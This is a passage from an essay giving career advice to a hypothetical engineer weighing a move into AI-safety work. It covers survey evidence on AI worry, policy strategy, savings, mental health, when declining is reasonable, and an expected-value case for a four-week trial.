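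An online essay claims that Seismic also found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but this is doubtful. Seismic's announcement of its results doesn't include those figures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two Seismic staff co-wrote four months later, reports that such concern was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. Seismic also ran its survey in a single month, so it could have found a fall only by comparing its results with an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question.

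Other surveys suggest that worry about AI in general is rising. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 and found more worry than in 2023, although most people still reported little worry. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Neither finding shows that people are more afraid of losing control of AI.

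How much people worry about a risk is also a poor guide to whether they will act on it. In focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. In the Social Change Lab's British trial, jobs scored only 58 out of 100 for willingness to act, while environmental harm scored 100. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a statement of concern.

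Opposition to data centres shows how strongly people can respond to a local problem. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are fighting them, and a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project in one small Pennsylvania town. But the residents mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills. If they win, the developer may build elsewhere, and no AI company has to make its models safer. A campaigner who wants safety rules would have to persuade these groups to support those rules as well.

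The engineer could find out where she is useful by spending a month on a specific request, such as asking local politicians to support independent testing of AI models. She should count the meetings and commitments she gets, not the people who say they are concerned.

### Policy work when governments aren't interested

Political interest in AI safety comes and goes. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit with the 2025 Paris meeting, where the American vice president said he hadn't come to talk about safety. She thinks people can still do useful work when ministers would rather discuss growth.

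Advocates can try to increase political interest by giving decision-makers better arguments or informing the public. They can also look for policies that reduce AI risk and serve a goal the government already has. For example, AI-assisted vaccine development could protect a country from engineered viruses and support its biotechnology industry. A government that wants economic growth or national security also has reasons to monitor what AI can do and to prepare for a large cyberattack. Whittlestone insists that the shared benefit must be real, because advocates who disguise a safety policy as something else will lose people's trust.

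Individuals can also prepare for a time when interest in AI risk returns, perhaps after an accident or a startling new capability. A detailed plan for regulation may have no effect this year but be what a minister needs after a crisis, so it can be worth writing even if it will probably never be used.

An engineer could be good at this preparation, because a rule that requires "adequate testing" is useless until somebody specifies the tests. She can find out whether she is without joining a government, by writing two pages on how to check one safety requirement and asking a policy researcher what is missing. A policy career suits people who can tolerate long periods without visible results, so she should also consider whether she would happily write another briefing after an official ignored the first.

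### Career stage, savings and health

A graduate has more reason than the engineer to choose a job for what it teaches. 80,000 Hours says career capital, meaning skills, connections and reputation, can matter more than direct impact at the start of a career, because junior staff usually achieve less and have longer to use what they learn. The engineer already has skills that safety organisations need, so she should apply for a few jobs before paying for a two-year course. A senior manager might contribute most by running an organisation that has grown faster than its staff have gained experience.

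People should keep saving at every stage of their career. During the Cold War, nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use the money. thezvi tells this story but still recommends building up assets and, except for a mortgage, not taking on debt in the hope of never having to repay it. Even someone who thinks there is a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2030 must see a 65% chance of reaching that date without it, with ordinary bills to pay. Savings also make it easier to leave a harmful job or accept a useful one that pays less.

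The engineer should work out how long she could manage without a salary. If she has $40,000, spends $4,000 a month and wants to keep $16,000 for emergencies, she can afford

(40,000 − 16,000)/4,000 = 6 months

of unpaid retraining or job-hunting. If a new job would pay less than she spends, she should do the same calculation for the gap. Someone with dependants or an insecure visa needs a larger reserve and may do better to test the work in the evenings.

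She should also protect her health. Someone who works 60 hours a week for a year and then can't work for six months has done no more than someone who works 40 hours a week over the same 18 months. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects advice from people who have struggled with fear about AI. One of them, Anna Salamon, argues that AI is an emergency in some sense, but not one in which most people would help by working to exhaustion. Others suggest judging oneself by one's own efforts and not by whether humanity survives, which is close to the Stoic answer.

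This advice comes from experience rather than clinical trials, and Scammell and DivineMango stress that what helps one person may harm another. They also warn that discussions of AI risk can worsen existing mental health conditions, and advise anyone who may be in crisis to see a professional. A simpler precaution is to keep up the parts of life unrelated to AI. thezvi, who considers catastrophe very likely, still advises people to have children if they want them, partly because a normal future could happen and partly because few people can live for years as though it won't.

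### When it is reasonable to decline

Someone may decline to work on AI risk because they think catastrophe is very unlikely, or because they could do more good elsewhere. An excellent vaccine researcher would probably do less good as an average AI policy analyst. A town's only doctor may be much harder to replace than a programmer in a crowded applicant pool.

People can also decline for personal reasons. They may have children to support, a parent to care for, or a history of anxiety that the subject makes worse. If moving would put a family's home at risk for a small, uncertain benefit, they probably shouldn't feel obliged to do it. People can use expected value to work out which option would do the most good, but it doesn't determine how much they must sacrifice for strangers.

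Declining is also sensible when every available job looks harmful. An engineer whose only offer is to make a frontier model more capable can stay where she is and keep applying. She might donate, vote with AI policy in mind or do none of these things for now. Declining is less defensible for someone who already builds advanced AI, because people who add to a risk have a stronger duty to think about it than bystanders do.

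### A four-week test

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that she would be a good fit for a safety job that would otherwise stay empty. If she is, moving adds 6 units a year. If she isn't, she produces nothing useful there and loses the 4 units she produces now. Moving without any further evidence has an expected value of

(0.3 × 6) − (0.7 × 4) = −1.

She should therefore stay if she has to decide today. But suppose a short trial would give the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not she is a good fit, and she moves only if it goes well. Then her expected gain is

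(0.3 × 0.8 × 6) − (0.7 × 0.2 × 4) = 0.88 units a year.

A good trial result would raise the chance that she is a good fit from 30% to 63%, and a bad one would lower it to about 10%. Moving is worthwhile if that chance is above 40%, so the trial could change her decision. Even if she took 40 hours from her present work for the trial, she would lose only about 0.08 units.

She could spend ten hours a week on it for four weeks:

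1. In the first week, she talks to three people who do the work and one who has left it. She asks what they did last Tuesday, which jobs are hard to fill and what new recruits usually lack.
2. In the second and third weeks, she does a small piece of real work, such as reproducing a published safety test on a freely available model or fixing a fault in a tool that researchers use.
3. In the fourth week, she shows the result to two people who hire for such jobs, asks whether they would interview her, and sends at least two applications.

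She should decide before she starts which results would change her plan, since it will be tempting to explain away a disappointing one.

| Result | Change of plan |
|---|---|
| Employers want to interview her now | Apply for jobs and skip the two-year course |
| They both name the same missing skill | Spend three months learning it, then repeat the test |
| The work is good, but they have many equally good applicants | Try a less popular role or give money instead |
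| She solves the practical problems but dislikes the research | Look for a supporting role |
| She keeps putting the work off, even with help | Stay put and try a different option later |
| She sleeps badly or can't stop thinking about catastrophe | Stop, and talk to a doctor if it continues |

If the two employers disagree, she should ask a third before she resigns. She should then arrange a paid trial or a few months' leave where possible, so that she can go back to her old job if she drew the wrong conclusions from the month.
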